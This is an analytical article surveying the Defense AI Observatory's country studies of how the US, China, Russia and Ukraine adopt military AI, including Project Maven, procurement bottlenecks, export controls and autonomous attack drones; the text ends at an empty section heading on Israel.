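# The Defense AI Observatory's country studies: how the United States, China, Russia and other states adopt military AI

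## The Observatory and how its country studies are made

The Defense AI Observatory (DAIO) is a research group at Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg, one of the two universities of the German armed forces (Bundeswehr). It studies how armed forces adopt artificial intelligence and publishes a numbered series of papers, the DAIO Studies, most of which cover a single country. "Defense AI" here means any use of AI by armed forces, from forecasting when a helicopter part will wear out to guiding a missile.

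Each country study describes how one defense ministry uses AI now, given its budget and suppliers, whereas much of the writing on military AI is about what the technology might do to war in general. Every study uses the same six headings, so a reader can compare Estonia with China.

### Who runs it and who pays

Heiko Borchert and Gary S. Schaal co-direct the Observatory, which belongs to the university's chair of political theory, held by Schaal. Borchert also runs a consulting firm on strategic affairs. Their group is part of a larger project, GhostPlay, which builds a simulated battlefield where AI-controlled forces fight each other and develop tactics. The sensor maker HENSOLDT (2021), a partner in GhostPlay, described the project's purpose as supporting tactical decisions at the highest operational speed. The other partners include the Hamburg university, Borchert's firm, and a German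 software company whose technology financial traders already use, according to Defense News' *German military's metaverse promises virtual foes with an AI punch* (2023). Janes lists several of the same partners in a naval sequel, GhostPlay@SEA.

The money comes from dtec.bw, the Bundeswehr's Center for Digital and Technology Research, which the two military universities run jointly. Defense News traces it to a €500 million COVID-19 package for high-tech defense research, spread over four years, with GhostPlay as one of several beneficiaries. According to the Observatory's own publications, the European Union's recovery program, NextGenerationEU, funds dtec.bw.

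Borchert and two colleagues, Torben Schütz and Joseph Verbovszky, began commissioning country studies in 2022. The first included *Evolution not Revolution* (Layton 2022), on Australia, and *Bright Prospects* (Payne 2022), on the United Kingdom. Some contributors have inside knowledge of the governments they describe; Payne, for example, has consulted for the British and American governments. The three colleagues then edited *The Very Long Game* (2024), an open-access book of 25 of the studies, updated and shortened. Fourteen of the 25 states it covers belong to NATO or the European Union, and none is in Africa or Latin America.

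The series has since filled some of the gaps. *A careful walk on thin ice* (Ario Bimo and Jatmiko, 2025) covered Indonesia in November 2025. *Controlled adaptation and integration* (Fiott, 2026), on Belgium, and *Fragmented efforts* (Moralez and Rivas, 2026), on Brazil, followed in March 2026. The most recent study, number 35, is *Small force, big data* (Steff, 2026), on New Zealand, published in July 2026. HENSOLDT had expected GhostPlay to end in 2024, but the university's catalogue still lists the New Zealand study under a dtec.bw project whose German title matches GhostPlay's purpose almost word for word. The Observatory also still has research staff, including Masuhr, who published a German-language paper with Schaal in August 2026 on public support for armed drones and AI systems (Masuhr and Schaal, 2026).

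### The six questions

Each study covers how a state thinks about, develops, organizes, funds, fields and trains for defense AI. Borchert and the other editors adapted these topics from a checklist that Western planners use when they introduce a new capability, which includes doctrine, organization, training, equipment and personnel. The studies cover more than drones and algorithms because, according to research on military innovation, a new technology changes little until ideas, institutions and habits change with it.

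The German study, *Master and Servant*, shows the kind of answers the questions produce. The editors, Borchert, Schütz and Verbovszky (2023), wrote it themselves. Under "thinking" they looked for the ideas that guide policy, and found that Germany's 2018 national AI strategy and its 2020 update don't cover defense at all. The Bundeswehr regards AI as a tool strictly subordinate to people. One interviewee spoke of "humanitarian precision", meaning that faster decisions are meant to serve a soldier with values.

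"Developing" covers research projects and the firms behind them. German projects cluster in command and control (how commanders receive information, decide and direct forces) and in intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, or ISR (finding out what is happening on and around the battlefield). Projects to make weapons more effective are rarer, because a better picture of the battlefield is easier to defend politically. "Organizing" covers who is responsible. The German study found the ministry and the services rebuilding their structures at different speeds, with weak means of coordinating the changes.

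Funding was harder to determine. A special fund for the Bundeswehr set aside more than €400 million over five years for research, technology and AI, or roughly €80 million a year, but that sum also pays for digital infrastructure. Borchert and colleagues used project budgets that are not public to estimate that actual spending on AI software is about €50 million a year. Comparing Germany with other states using the published figure would therefore overstate its spending on AI software.

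Under "Fielding", the studies separate what forces use from what they plan. Systems in use in Germany in 2023 included one that scans open sources for early signs of a crisis, radar warning receivers on helicopters, image processing in missiles, and warehouse software. The last heading is training, most of which was still planned in Germany. The staff college intended to add AI to its curriculum from 2024, and the Observatory's own university was setting up degrees in the subject.

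### Motives, people and waves

Borchert's introduction to the book compares the 25 sets of answers by sorting the states in several ways, first by motive. Some states want defense AI because of a named threat, as the United States and China do with each other. Others, including France and Italy, fear falling behind. A third group has no such concern and treats AI as a general improvement to what its forces already do, which tends to leave its priorities vaguer. Borchert counts most states in this third group, yet the introduction lists twelve, nearly half the total, under threat. The groups overlap (Greece has two motives and Taiwan all three), so they are more useful as a list of pressures on governments than as separate categories.

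The relation between people and machines comes next. A human-centered approach uses AI to assist people, not replace them, while a technology-centered one aims for machines that act on their own and coordinate directly with other machines.

The last distinction, between kinds of AI, comes from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, which divides the field into three waves. First-wave systems apply rules written by human experts. Second-wave systems learn patterns from large data sets. For example, a neural network trained on enough labeled aerial photographs can pick out tanks in new ones. Third-wave systems, as DARPA imagines them, would reason in context, taking into account uncertainty, the consequences of an action and how an adversary might respond.

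Consider an air-defense battery with four missiles left. A second-wave system can identify the object on the radar as a cheap drone. Deciding whether to fire is a different problem, because a missile fired now won't be available if cruise missiles arrive in ten minutes. Borchert mentions one mathematical model for such problems, the Markov decision process. The situation is a state *s*. An action *a* earns a reward *R*(*s*, *a*) and moves the world to a new state *s′* with probability *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*). The solution is a policy, a rule that picks an action for every state to maximize the expected total reward over the whole sequence, not just the next reward. The basic model assumes that the decision maker knows the current state, which isn't true of a commander whose sensors are jammed.

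The two kinds of system also need different tests. Accuracy and the rate of false alarms are enough to test a program that recognizes tanks. Borchert proposes testing a program that chooses tactics for exploitability, which is how much an opponent can gain from the program's less than optimal moves.

The line between the waves is less clear than this suggests. In 2019 a program built by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reached the top human level in the video game StarCraft II with much of the map hidden from it. That result is a counterexample to Borchert's argument that reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, had its great successes in games with perfect information, which war never offers. Large language models are also hard to classify. They learn from enormous data sets, as second-wave systems do, but Borchert reads Chinese experiments with using them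 to direct drone swarms as a possible early step beyond the second wave, while doubting that such a swarm would survive real combat.

### One cell out of four

Crossing the last two distinctions gives a grid with four cells. (First-wave systems drop out, as no state builds its plans around them.)

| | Second-wave AI: learns from data | Third-wave AI: reasons in context |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology-centered** | no state | no state |
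| **Human-centered** | all 25 states | no state |

Borchert's main result in early 2024 was that armed forces, rich and poor, in democracies and dictatorships, were all using data-driven AI under human control, mostly to do existing tasks better. The abstract of the introduction to *The Very Long Game* calls this a collective "lock-in". Borchert concludes that rivals who think alike will seldom surprise each other, and that the real upset would come when one of them moved to another cell. The introduction names the United States as the most likely to turn to third-wave AI, with China following, and Ukraine, Israel and Turkey as among the most likely to give machines more freedom.

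The grid simplifies the chapter's account. Borchert describes Turkey and Ukraine as already moving gradually toward the technology-centered view and lists eight more states as undecided, which makes ten of the 25. On the other axis, the United States was already exploring third-wave AI through DARPA's programs. The finding accurately describes where most practice stood, but it leaves out much of the change in what governments wanted, some of which has continued. In *Book Review*, published in the *Australian Army Journal*, Hamilton and Hepworth (2025) read the Ukrainian chapter as a sign that keeping a human in control of each action may be out of date, because jammed radio links make direct control a disadvantage. They add that Ukraine has since claimed that some of the drones that struck Russian airfields in Operation Spider's Web used AI, even after losing contact with their operators.

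### How far the comparison can be trusted

The studies use open sources and interviews. The German study draws on interviews with more than a dozen senior officers and industry experts, all anonymous. Outsiders cannot check these interviews or the unpublished budgets behind the €50 million estimate. Secrecy is a bigger problem in other countries. Military AI is also hard to observe because it is software inside a sensor or a missile, so someone who watches a missile hit cannot tell whether AI guided it.

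Borchert acknowledges other weaknesses. The book is a snapshot of late 2023 and early 2024, now nearly three years old. The comparison sometimes treats a single project as a national priority, which can make a modest trial look like a policy. Spending figures run from a few hundred thousand euros or dollars a year to almost $5 billion in the United States, but spending is almost impossible to compare because some governments publish nothing and budget laws define the categories differently. Borchert therefore declines to rank states by spending and considers the popular question of who leads in defense AI misleading, since no single measure captures ideas, organization, technology and operations together.

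Another difficulty is the overlap between the introduction and GhostPlay. The introduction measures states against third-wave AI and finds nearly all of them lacking, and Defense News reports that third-wave algorithms are GhostPlay's distinguishing feature. Borchert bases his definition of AI and his classification of its methods partly on the work of Christian Brandlhuber, chief technology officer of 21strategies, a Munich company in the GhostPlay group. The introduction also singles out Germany for preparing the ground for AI that plans missions and develops tactics. *Erfolg braucht Taktik* ("Success Needs Tactics"), by Borchert, Brandlhuber and Schaal, credits GhostPlay with establishing AI-based development of tactics as a German capability.

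None of this refutes Borchert's argument. Borchert reasons that second-wave AI developed in consumer businesses, where millions of people hand over data in exchange for a service, and that armed forces have no such supply. The data they do collect describes past operations, against an enemy who will behave differently next time. Processing it takes staff, computing power, energy and bandwidth, all of which run short in a war. A strategy that copies these firms' reliance on large amounts of data may therefore slow armed forces down.

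Hamilton and Hepworth largely accept the diagnosis. They call the book the most comprehensive analysis of its type to date and add another danger, that an enemy will tamper with the data a system trains or acts on. Their summary also simplifies the book. They report that most Western-aligned states have copied the American model of a chief AI officer with a project office, but according to the abstract to *The Very Long Game*, most of the 25 states gave the task to existing bodies. They also call the 25 states a representative sample, although it leaves out entire continents.

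They disagree with Borchert about the remedy. They would keep data-centered methods but bring them closer to the soldiers who use them, with computing power near the front and specialists who can adapt a system to a particular unit or opponent. They are also wary of synthetic data, the artificial examples used when real ones are scarce, because developers have to guess what future enemies and battlefields will look like. The designers of a simulated battlefield such as GhostPlay have to make the same guess.

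## The United States and China

The 2023 studies of the United States and China each describe a country whose companies and universities are well ahead of its armed forces in AI. Both militaries struggle to turn that civilian lead into equipment and to find people who can use it.

### American research and a cautious military

Kahn (2023), in *Risky Incrementalism*, argues that the United States leads the world in AI research but its military is slow to adopt the results. Less than 3 percent of American AI publications had government sponsorship, so the Department of Defense has to adopt technology that others are developing. Its buying procedures are slower for software than for weapons and other hardware. Kahn also blames a shortage of technical staff, data scattered among offices that don't share it, and a preference for proven equipment.

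Project Maven is Kahn's example of adoption done well. The Pentagon set it up in April 2017 to help analysts who had more drone video than they could watch. Its software used computer vision to find objects in the footage, classify them and alert an analyst, at first for the campaign against the Islamic State. The small team drew its members from several offices. It took care to label and clean the data, consulted users throughout development, and worked in 90-day "sprints", each meant to end with an algorithm running inside an existing military program. Within a year Maven's first models were supporting combat operations, despite a protest by thousands of Google employees. After the protest, Google let its Maven contract lapse.

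After Maven applied AI to one task, the Pentagon tried to expand its use across the whole department. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, founded in 2018, had money and visibility but no authority to make the services cooperate. It also never settled whether its job was to write algorithms or to help the services write their own. As many as fifteen defense organizations were soon funding or working on AI, often without formal coordination. In 2022 the Pentagon merged the center, its digital service and its chief data officer into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), reasoning that the people in charge of AI should also manage the data it needs. Kahn welcomed the merger but thought it too recent to judge.

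Kahn uses aircraft as evidence of resistance. The X-47B, an experimental uncrewed jet, landed on aircraft carriers and refueled in the air with little human supervision. The Air Force saw the joint program behind it as a threat to the F-35 fighter and dropped out, and the Navy cancelled it a few years later after an internal dispute. Kahn repeats a claim that these prototypes often outperformed crewed aircraft, but the source, an article calling aviators the biggest threat to carrier aviation, is not neutral. The Alpha Dogfight trials, in which DARPA trained algorithms to beat a human pilot in simulated air combat, also won praise but had not led to any system in service by early 2023. They are weaker evidence than the X-47B, because software that wins in a simulator is still years away from flying an aircraft the military could buy.

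### Two valleys of death

Kahn's figures suggest that much AI research was under way but little of it was tied to a particular weapon. Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI estimated that about 305 unclassified Pentagon research programs, worth a combined $5 billion or so, specified the use of AI in fiscal 2021. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, counted nearly 700 AI projects in the same year. Only 17 of 88 major weapons programs had an AI project clearly linked to them. Most of the projects had no particular buyer because they were general ones that might later serve several weapons, so the 19 percent share isn't a success rate.

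Defense officials call the gap between a working prototype and equipment that forces buy and use the "valley of death". Borchert and the other editors see two such gaps, both especially pronounced in the United States. The first is between an idea and a finished product. The second is between government research and procurement, when a research office has paid for something that works but no service has made it a program of record, with its own approved place in the budget.

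According to Kahn, the services want technology that is more mature than the research agencies are willing to fund, so nobody pays for the stage in between. In the early 1960s, a new technology took about five years on average to cross this gap. It can now take a decade or more, by which time software is obsolete. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the forces, awarded $892.7 million in contracts between 2016 and 2021, but it too has trouble securing procurement money. Maven got around the problem by attaching its software to programs that already had budgets. Borchert notes that even Maven met resistance when it had to move from its small team into the regular organization.

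People with AI skills are also scarce. In one survey of 254 graduates of American doctoral programs in AI, only 31 percent would consider a government job. Respondents cited poor access to data and computing power among the drawbacks. Fewer than one in five had heard from a government recruiter, while large companies had approached four in five.

### The American military in 2026

Defense Secretary Hegseth issued a new AI strategy in January 2026 that calls for an "AI-first" force. According to Kim (2026), an attorney's self-published account, it was signed on January 9 and released on January 12. A second memorandum, signed the same day as the strategy, ordered an overhaul of Advana, the department's data platform. According to Kim, both documents addressed the tendency of each part of the department to treat its data as its own property. The Pentagon had created the CDAO four years earlier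 partly to end that practice.

Some of Kahn's account is out of date. Steckler's (2026) paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, describes Maven as a central tool in the war with Iran. Palantir now supplies Maven, which has added large language models to its computer vision. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that computer vision had raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000. Adding Anthropic's model Claude, which streamlined the operators' work, raised it to 5,000.

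American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of that war, roughly 340 a day. If the official's figure is right, the software could process many times more targets than the forces were hitting, so something else limited the campaign. Steckler compares the pace of strikes to the bomb counts of the Vietnam War, which were a poor guide to who was winning. An airstrike on a school in Minab, which Steckler does not attribute to AI, killed more than 175 children and teachers and is under formal investigation.

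Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, uses drones to examine eight barriers to adoption: technology, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units, and the required human approval for the use of force. Several of these affected the Replicator program, which the Pentagon launched in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered hundreds, most of them Switchblades, a flying munition that costs about $100,000 and had struggled in Ukraine. To save time, officials had given Replicator no separate budget line, so it depended on money from the services, which insisted on using their existing contracts and chose the aircraft by committee. Two offices managed the Switchblade purchase, one for the aircraft and one for its munition. Units received the drones without new doctrine for using them.

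Replicator ran into the gap that Kahn describes between research and procurement, even though it did buy equipment. The purchases didn't settle who would pay for more or how forces would fight with it. The Army had made a similar mistake with the Shadow drone. It paired Shadows with Apache helicopters from 2014, although the drone took too long to launch and couldn't fly in some weather that the Apache could. Some units left their Shadows at home when they deployed. The Army kept the arrangement until 2025, and Steckler's squadron won an award partly for its commitment to it. So a military whose culture, according to Kahn, resists new technology can also keep using a new technology that has failed.

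Politics has become harder to predict. Shanahan, the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told Steckler that when he asked a House committee for money to experiment with, it demanded that he account for every line. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over using AI for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which revived the protests of the Maven years among employees of the leading AI companies. Meanwhile the administration has removed some useful obstacles. In May 2025 it cut the staff of the Pentagon's testing office by nearly 74 percent and its budget by 80 percent. Steckler argues that these cuts could slow adoption, because soldiers won't rely on systems they don't trust. In 2024, during the fighting with the Houthis in Yemen, the captain of an American warship put off installing an AI-based software update for that reason.

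One good counterexample is LUCAS, an attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed. SpektreWorks, a firm with perhaps fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract for it in the summer of 2025, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later. The Pentagon can evidently buy a simple weapon quickly when it wants to, but it has yet to do so on a large scale or with drones that need no pilot.

### Intelligentized warfare

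Chinese official documents describe modern war as moving from mechanization to "informatization", the spread of digital networks. Since 2014 they have added a third stage, "intelligentization", in which AI becomes central to how forces fight. Lee (2023), in *Overtaking on the Curve?*, finds the People's Liberation Army (PLA) working on all three at once. China's 2019 defense white paper describes intelligentized war as still emerging, at a time when the PLA had yet to finish mechanizing. The official targets are full modernization by 2035 and a "world class" military by 2050. The study's title comes from a senior Chinese military science official, who hoped that AI would let China pass more advanced forces at the bend in the road.

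The PLA wants AI for system-versus-system warfare. Its doctrine treats war as a contest between whole operational systems, made up of sensors, networks, headquarters and weapons. The side that collects and processes information faster can decide sooner and strike many parts of the enemy's system at once, while a slower force would have to attack them one after another. Cutting a data link makes a radar less useful, and losing the radar leaves a missile battery without targets. These failures add up until the enemy can no longer fight as a coordinated force, even if many of its ships and aircraft are intact. Chinese writers have in mind how quickly American-led forces paralyzed Iraq in 1991.

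Most of this plan is borrowed from the United States or directed against it. China's interest in intelligentization grew after 2014, when the Pentagon announced its Third Offset Strategy, a plan to use technologies such as AI to offset Chinese and Russian advances. Chinese authors point out that the American plan was a response to Chinese missiles and other means of keeping American forces at a distance. According to Steckler, China is now reportedly training soldiers in "counter-AI warfare", which includes corrupting an enemy's data and exploiting weaknesses in its algorithms. This closely fits the system-versus-system idea, because AI that an enemy depends on is another part of its system that China can attack.

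Chinese writers mostly take the human-centered view. Lee thinks any move toward greater autonomy will stay at the lower levels of command, because the Communist Party insists on leading in all matters. Party control could also create uses for AI that other armed forces wouldn't think of. Lee suggests, for example, that software might check whether a choice of target conforms to Party directives.

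The PLA's use of AI was well behind its theory in 2023. A Chinese assessment from 2018 found that the PLA lacked AI tools to process all the information its sensors collected, a problem the United States had started Maven to address a year earlier. A survey of state media in 2021 concluded that the PLA had no agreed view of what AI fundamentally is, and without one it could hardly write doctrine. The PLA was further along with uncrewed systems, and all four of its services had drones by 2018. It had also used AI in war games since at least 2017, on a scale that one American analyst judged larger than in the United States. Lee doubts that simulation can make up for the PLA's lack of recent combat experience.

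### Civilian firms, scarce talent and American chips

The PLA does little of China's AI research itself. A 2021 survey of the national academic database found only one PLA institution among the 20 largest publishers of AI articles. The policy of military-civil fusion is meant to close this gap by drawing on civilian firms and universities for military technology. Lee describes it as an attempt to open a closed and fragmented defense industry to outsiders, which is less complete than foreign governments often assume when they take the policy as a sign that every Chinese company works for the army. One expert put the long-term goal at 70 to 80 percent of the integration that the United States already has.

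Some of the links are close. Seven universities known as the "Seven Sons of National Defense" work openly on weapons, and one of them, Harbin Engineering University, developed an autonomous submersible that appeared in the 2019 National Day parade. The internet company Alibaba has a joint venture with the arms maker Norinco for positioning data. The state also named 15 private firms to lead particular fields of AI, such as autonomous driving, choosing companies that were already ahead.

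Civilian firms supply the PLA but also compete with it for skilled workers. The Chinese government estimated in 2020 that the economy would be short of 480,000 skilled AI workers by 2022, and the shortage was worst among top researchers. China attracts little AI talent from abroad. One 2019 estimate found that more than 90 percent of its AI talent was homegrown, whereas a large share of the AI specialists working in the United States come from China. The PLA reportedly had recruitment stations at more than 2,500 colleges and universities by early 2019 and has tried to improve benefits for its civilian staff.

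The United States has also created a shortage of chips in China. In October 2022 it restricted China's access to the most advanced processors and memory chips, and to the equipment for making them, citing China's military use of AI. The rules also limit what Americans may do for the Chinese chip industry. Lee expected them to hurt Chinese AI in general more than the PLA. Within weeks the chip designer Nvidia was offering a slower chip that complied with the rules. A Chinese nuclear weapons laboratory under American export restrictions since 1997 was still getting American chips in 2022. Armed forces need relatively few advanced chips, and small numbers are easy to smuggle.

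American drone makers, in turn, rely on China for cheaper parts such as batteries and rare earths. One manufacturer told Steckler that building without Chinese components costs about a hundred times as much. Export controls may therefore slow the training of large models in China but do little to limit its production of the simple drones that both countries would need in large numbers.

### Counting Chinese contracts

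The most often quoted numbers in Lee's China study come from *Harnessed Lightning*, a 2021 report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET estimated that the PLA spends between $1.6 billion and $2.7 billion a year on AI, based partly on the share of the defense budget that goes to equipment. It also examined 343 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020, more than a third of which were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles. CSET identified 273 suppliers, and 61 percent of the awards went to private companies, many of them founded since 2010.

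CSET considered this spending roughly equal to the American military's, which is hard to reconcile with Kahn's $5 billion. The discrepancy probably comes from different ways of counting. Stanford's figure covers research programs that specify the use of AI, and some of that money may pay for other things. For 2024 the Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI research and testing, which is within CSET's range for China. Neither country's total is complete. The Chinese estimate omits classified programs and much of the work in universities and companies that the PLA doesn't pay for directly.

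Lee reads the contracts as confirming the leading role of the civilian economy. That became less certain when CSET analyzed 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024 and found established defense firms in the lead. Both findings can be true, because private firms can together win most of the contracts while the biggest individual suppliers are established defense firms. But CSET's finding weakens the idea that start-ups are displacing the state's arms makers. Neither the award notices nor the procurement requests that CSET studied in 2026 can show whether the equipment works or whether troops use it.

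### The same obstacles under authoritarian rule

Borchert concludes from the chapters on China, Iran and Russia that authoritarian states face the same obstacles to adopting defense AI as democracies do. Their leaders can order the armed forces to adopt civilian technology, but an arms industry with power of its own can still obstruct it. These leaders are also unlikely to risk the survival of their regimes on immature technology.

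The China study supports much of this. Xi Jinping has endorsed military AI and forced through major reforms, yet the PLA lacks skilled people, and its theorists are still trying to convince officers of the basics of system warfare. Like the Pentagon, the PLA also reorganizes often. The Strategic Support Force, created in the mid-2010s to bring space, cyber and electronic warfare together, was one of the bodies best placed to use AI. China abolished it in April 2024 and divided its work among separate forces. Hegseth's experience suggests that these problems have little to do with the type of government. A US defense secretary can also give orders, but American units have still set aside equipment they found useless.

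Some obstacles to military AI adoption in the United States have no clear Chinese counterpart. Google could withdraw from Project Maven, and Anthropic could argue with the Pentagon in public, but Chinese firms have internal Party committees and a legal duty to cooperate on national security. However, political commissars and Party committees also share in military decisions, which could slow the decisions that AI is supposed to speed up.

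The claim is hardest to check for procurement. Kahn could draw on public audits, but Lee has no Chinese equivalent of the 17 weapons programs out of 88. Lee does report that the PLA tends to build one prototype after another and then move quickly into mass production once a model satisfies it. This points toward a Chinese advantage, because the gap between research and procurement may be narrower in China than in the United States. But that record is for hardware, which the Pentagon was also good at, so it may not carry over to AI.

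## Russia and Israel

In 2023, the Observatory published its study of Russia, about a year into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and its study of Israel, four months before the Gaza war began. Events since then have been a harder test of these two studies than of most others in the series.

### Russia's plans in 2023

Zysk argues in *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities* that Russian leaders are interested in defense AI because they hope it will narrow the gap with Western forces faster than matching them weapon for weapon would. Their other reason is fear that an enemy with better AI could win a conflict before it officially began.

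Russian military writers distinguish "automation" from "intellectualization". Automation is an old Soviet strength, and the Granit anti-ship missile of the 1980s carried algorithms in its onboard computer. Intellectualization means machine learning and systems that can adapt to new situations, an area where Russia is less advanced. Official claims about "AI" weapons can refer to either. Russia's position on human control is just as ambiguous. It officially considers the loss of meaningful human control over a weapon unacceptable, but it opposes any binding treaty on autonomous weapons, and in 2022 its diplomats argued at the United Nations that such weapons are free of human failings like panic and the desire for revenge.

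The Russian state directs most of the work. Sberbank, a state-owned bank, played a major role in drafting the national AI strategy of 2019. The defense ministry's best-known research center is ERA, a technology park on the Black Sea that opened in 2018 and has laboratories and a small factory for prototypes. By 2020 the ministry's innovation network included more than 1,200 organizations, yet the ministry was thought to be doing too little to put AI into practice. In 2021 it set up an AI department to keep a database of useful technologies, recommend which to pursue and send the chosen projects to ERA for testing.

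Some of ERA's researchers are conscripts. Since 2013 the ministry has placed selected recruits in "military scientific units", where they do research as their military service. It hopes they will stay on as lieutenants or civilian specialists, and offers ERA's staff housing near the sea. Eight of these units had moved to ERA by 2022, although the plan had been for twenty by 2020.

Russia's military spending on AI is secret, and it would be hard to measure anyway because almost all of its advanced weapons programs include AI. Zysk therefore looks at civilian budgets, which were shrinking. A 2019 government plan called for 56.8 billion rubles for AI over four years. The December 2022 version provided 24.6 billion over seven years, about a quarter as much per year. The armed forces may have avoided similar cuts, since the share of the state budget for the military and security services was due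 to rise from 24 percent in 2022 to about 33 percent in 2023.

Many Russian systems are said to use AI, including the national command center in Moscow, an electronic warfare system called Bylina that prioritizes enemy signals for jamming, and the guidance systems of some nuclear missiles. Much of this information comes from Russian officials and state media, and some of the robots said to use AI were still experimental. The evidence for influence operations is better. Russian drones have imitated cell phone towers to send threatening messages to enemy soldiers, and a faked video showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender. Zysk concluded that Russian defense AI was still at an early stage.

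Zysk expected the war to make progress harder. Nvidia had stopped selling its processors in Russia, foreign technology companies had left, and many software specialists had fled, especially after the mobilization of September 2022. Zysk thought Russia was unlikely to become a world leader in AI and was very uncertain whether its forces could adopt the technology widely in the short or medium term.

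### Why jamming favors autonomy

Ukraine entered the war with a strong software industry and a mostly state-owned arms industry that made little use of it. According to the Ukraine chapter of *The Very Long Game*, volunteers and private firms led the work on AI in 2022, and the government began to organize and fund it more systematically in 2023. One company built a network of acoustic sensors that recognizes incoming missiles and drones. The time needed to certify a new drone fell from about a year to one or two months.

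Most small drones are vulnerable because they depend on a radio link. The pilot steers by video from the drone's camera, and a jammer can cut off both the video and the controls. Machine vision solves part of the problem. The pilot marks a target on the screen, the onboard computer stores its image, and software steers the drone toward it even if the link fails. A person still chooses the target in this case, but if the computer does that too, the drone needs no link at all.

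The Ukraine chapter gives other reasons for taking that last step. Only two to five seconds may pass between identifying a target and striking it, so human approval can become a formality. Remote-control equipment makes each drone more expensive. After an attack, no one can reliably tell whether a person was flying the drone, so it is hard to verify that an enemy is obeying a ban.

Because both armies face heavy jamming, they have looked for similar solutions. Borchert found in early 2024 that they were using AI for almost the same purposes, including reconnaissance, fire support, drones and influence operations, and found it hard to see how either could gain an advantage this way. But the comparison covers what the armies used AI for, not how well it worked. Ukraine's Delta system combines information from drones, satellites and other sensors on a shared map of the battlefield. In early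 2025 Russian military scholars put their own forces one and a half to two years behind Ukraine in such software, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*. (CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is a research institute in Washington.)

Autonomous drones also came into use more slowly than their advocates expected. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025), a report for the Institute for the Study of War, found that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale by June 2025. Footage from early 2024 showed a Russian Lancet drone lock onto an armored vehicle, then swerve at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years called the technology "raw" and said that the cameras on small attack drones couldn't recognize a target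 500 meters away.

Both armies turned to a simpler answer to jamming, a drone that trails a fiber-optic cable. The cable carries the video and the controls, so there is no radio signal to jam and the pilot keeps control. It also adds weight and limits the drone's range. Jamming gives armies a strong reason to want autonomy, but they can use alternatives such as cables while the software is unreliable.

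### The V2U drone

Stepanenko also described a Russian drone that chose its own targets. In May 2025 Russian forces were launching 30 to 50 a day, in test groups of two to six, with differently colored wings so the drones could recognize one another. The description matches the V2U, a case study in CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*.

Ukrainian specialists have taken apart captured V2Us. Those from June and July 2025 contained modems for the mobile phone network, so an operator could have been in contact with them. Those from October and November had no means of outside communication. A small onboard Nvidia computer detects objects in the camera image with YOLOv5, a freely available program. The drone can navigate without GPS by comparing the ground below with stored terrain data. CSIS concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous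 weapon in combat.

The missing modem is good evidence that nobody could redirect the later drones in flight or call them off. The drones' record of telling military trucks from civilian ones is worrying. In May 2025 seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a cluster of vehicles and civilians, circled and attacked. CSIS treats this as the drones choosing targets as a group. However, the attack happened months before the versions without modems appeared, so an operator may have been involved.

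In early 2024, Borchert found no country that had given second-wave AI the freedom to act, and counted Russia among the undecided. If CSIS is right about the later drones, Russia has since given it that freedom.

### Zysk's forecasts and the war

Events in the war have supported much of what Zysk wrote about the weaknesses of state-led innovation. Kronshtadt, a drone maker that depends on government contracts, has promoted AI-controlled swarms since 2021, but CSIS found no evidence that it had fielded any. By August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. Russia's plan for one automated network linking sensors, commanders and weapons has also stalled. An earlier system for frontline units had unreliable data links and poor resistance to jamming. The ministry announced another, called Svod, in August 2025.

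Smaller programs have been more successful. One, Glaz/Groza, began with an unknown developer and is now in fairly wide use. A drone operator places a crosshair on a target and clicks. Glaz works out the coordinates and sends them to a tablet running Groza, which calculates how to aim the gun. After the first shell lands, the operator marks the point of impact and Groza corrects the aim. CSIS reports that the system cut the time from detection to impact from hours to a few minutes. Most of it is ordinary calculation, not AI, and people make the decisions. But in 2025 the military also began collecting drone footage and strike results systematically, partly to train AI models.

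Russia has adopted simple military AI more widely than Zysk expected. Volunteers first built the Molniya attack drone in garage workshops from foam and plywood, reportedly for about $300 each. The state then paid for mass production, and every version now being mass-produced has basic machine vision for the final approach. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 Lancets, which cost about $50,000 each.

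Project Archangel, founded by an entrepreneur in 2022, opened drone schools in about 20 Russian cities and trained thousands of people, typically in two to three months. The defense ministry copied parts of this approach in 2024 when it created Rubicon, a combat unit whose drone operators also work as instructors. These schools have probably done more for the use of AI at the front than the scientific units at ERA, because the army needed operators and quick feedback more than researchers.

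Zysk was right that Russia depends on foreign chips, but sanctions haven't cut off the supply. CSIS examined 705 components from captured drones that could support AI and found that American companies had made 57 percent of the processors and 69 percent of the memory. Many such parts now reach Russia through China and Hong Kong. As with China, export controls are a bigger obstacle to training large AI models than to building drones. Russian developers therefore adapt foreign models that anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Adapting a model also takes fewer specialists than building one, which reduces the damage from the loss of specialists. Zysk's forecast that Russia would not lead the world in AI still holds, but that has mattered less on the battlefield than seemed likely in 2023.

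Stepanenko worried that the Kremlin's growing control over volunteer groups would stifle the people behind much of this progress. Putin has since centralized AI policy further. A presidential commission created in February 2026 includes the defense minister and the head of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service.

### Israel's organized mess

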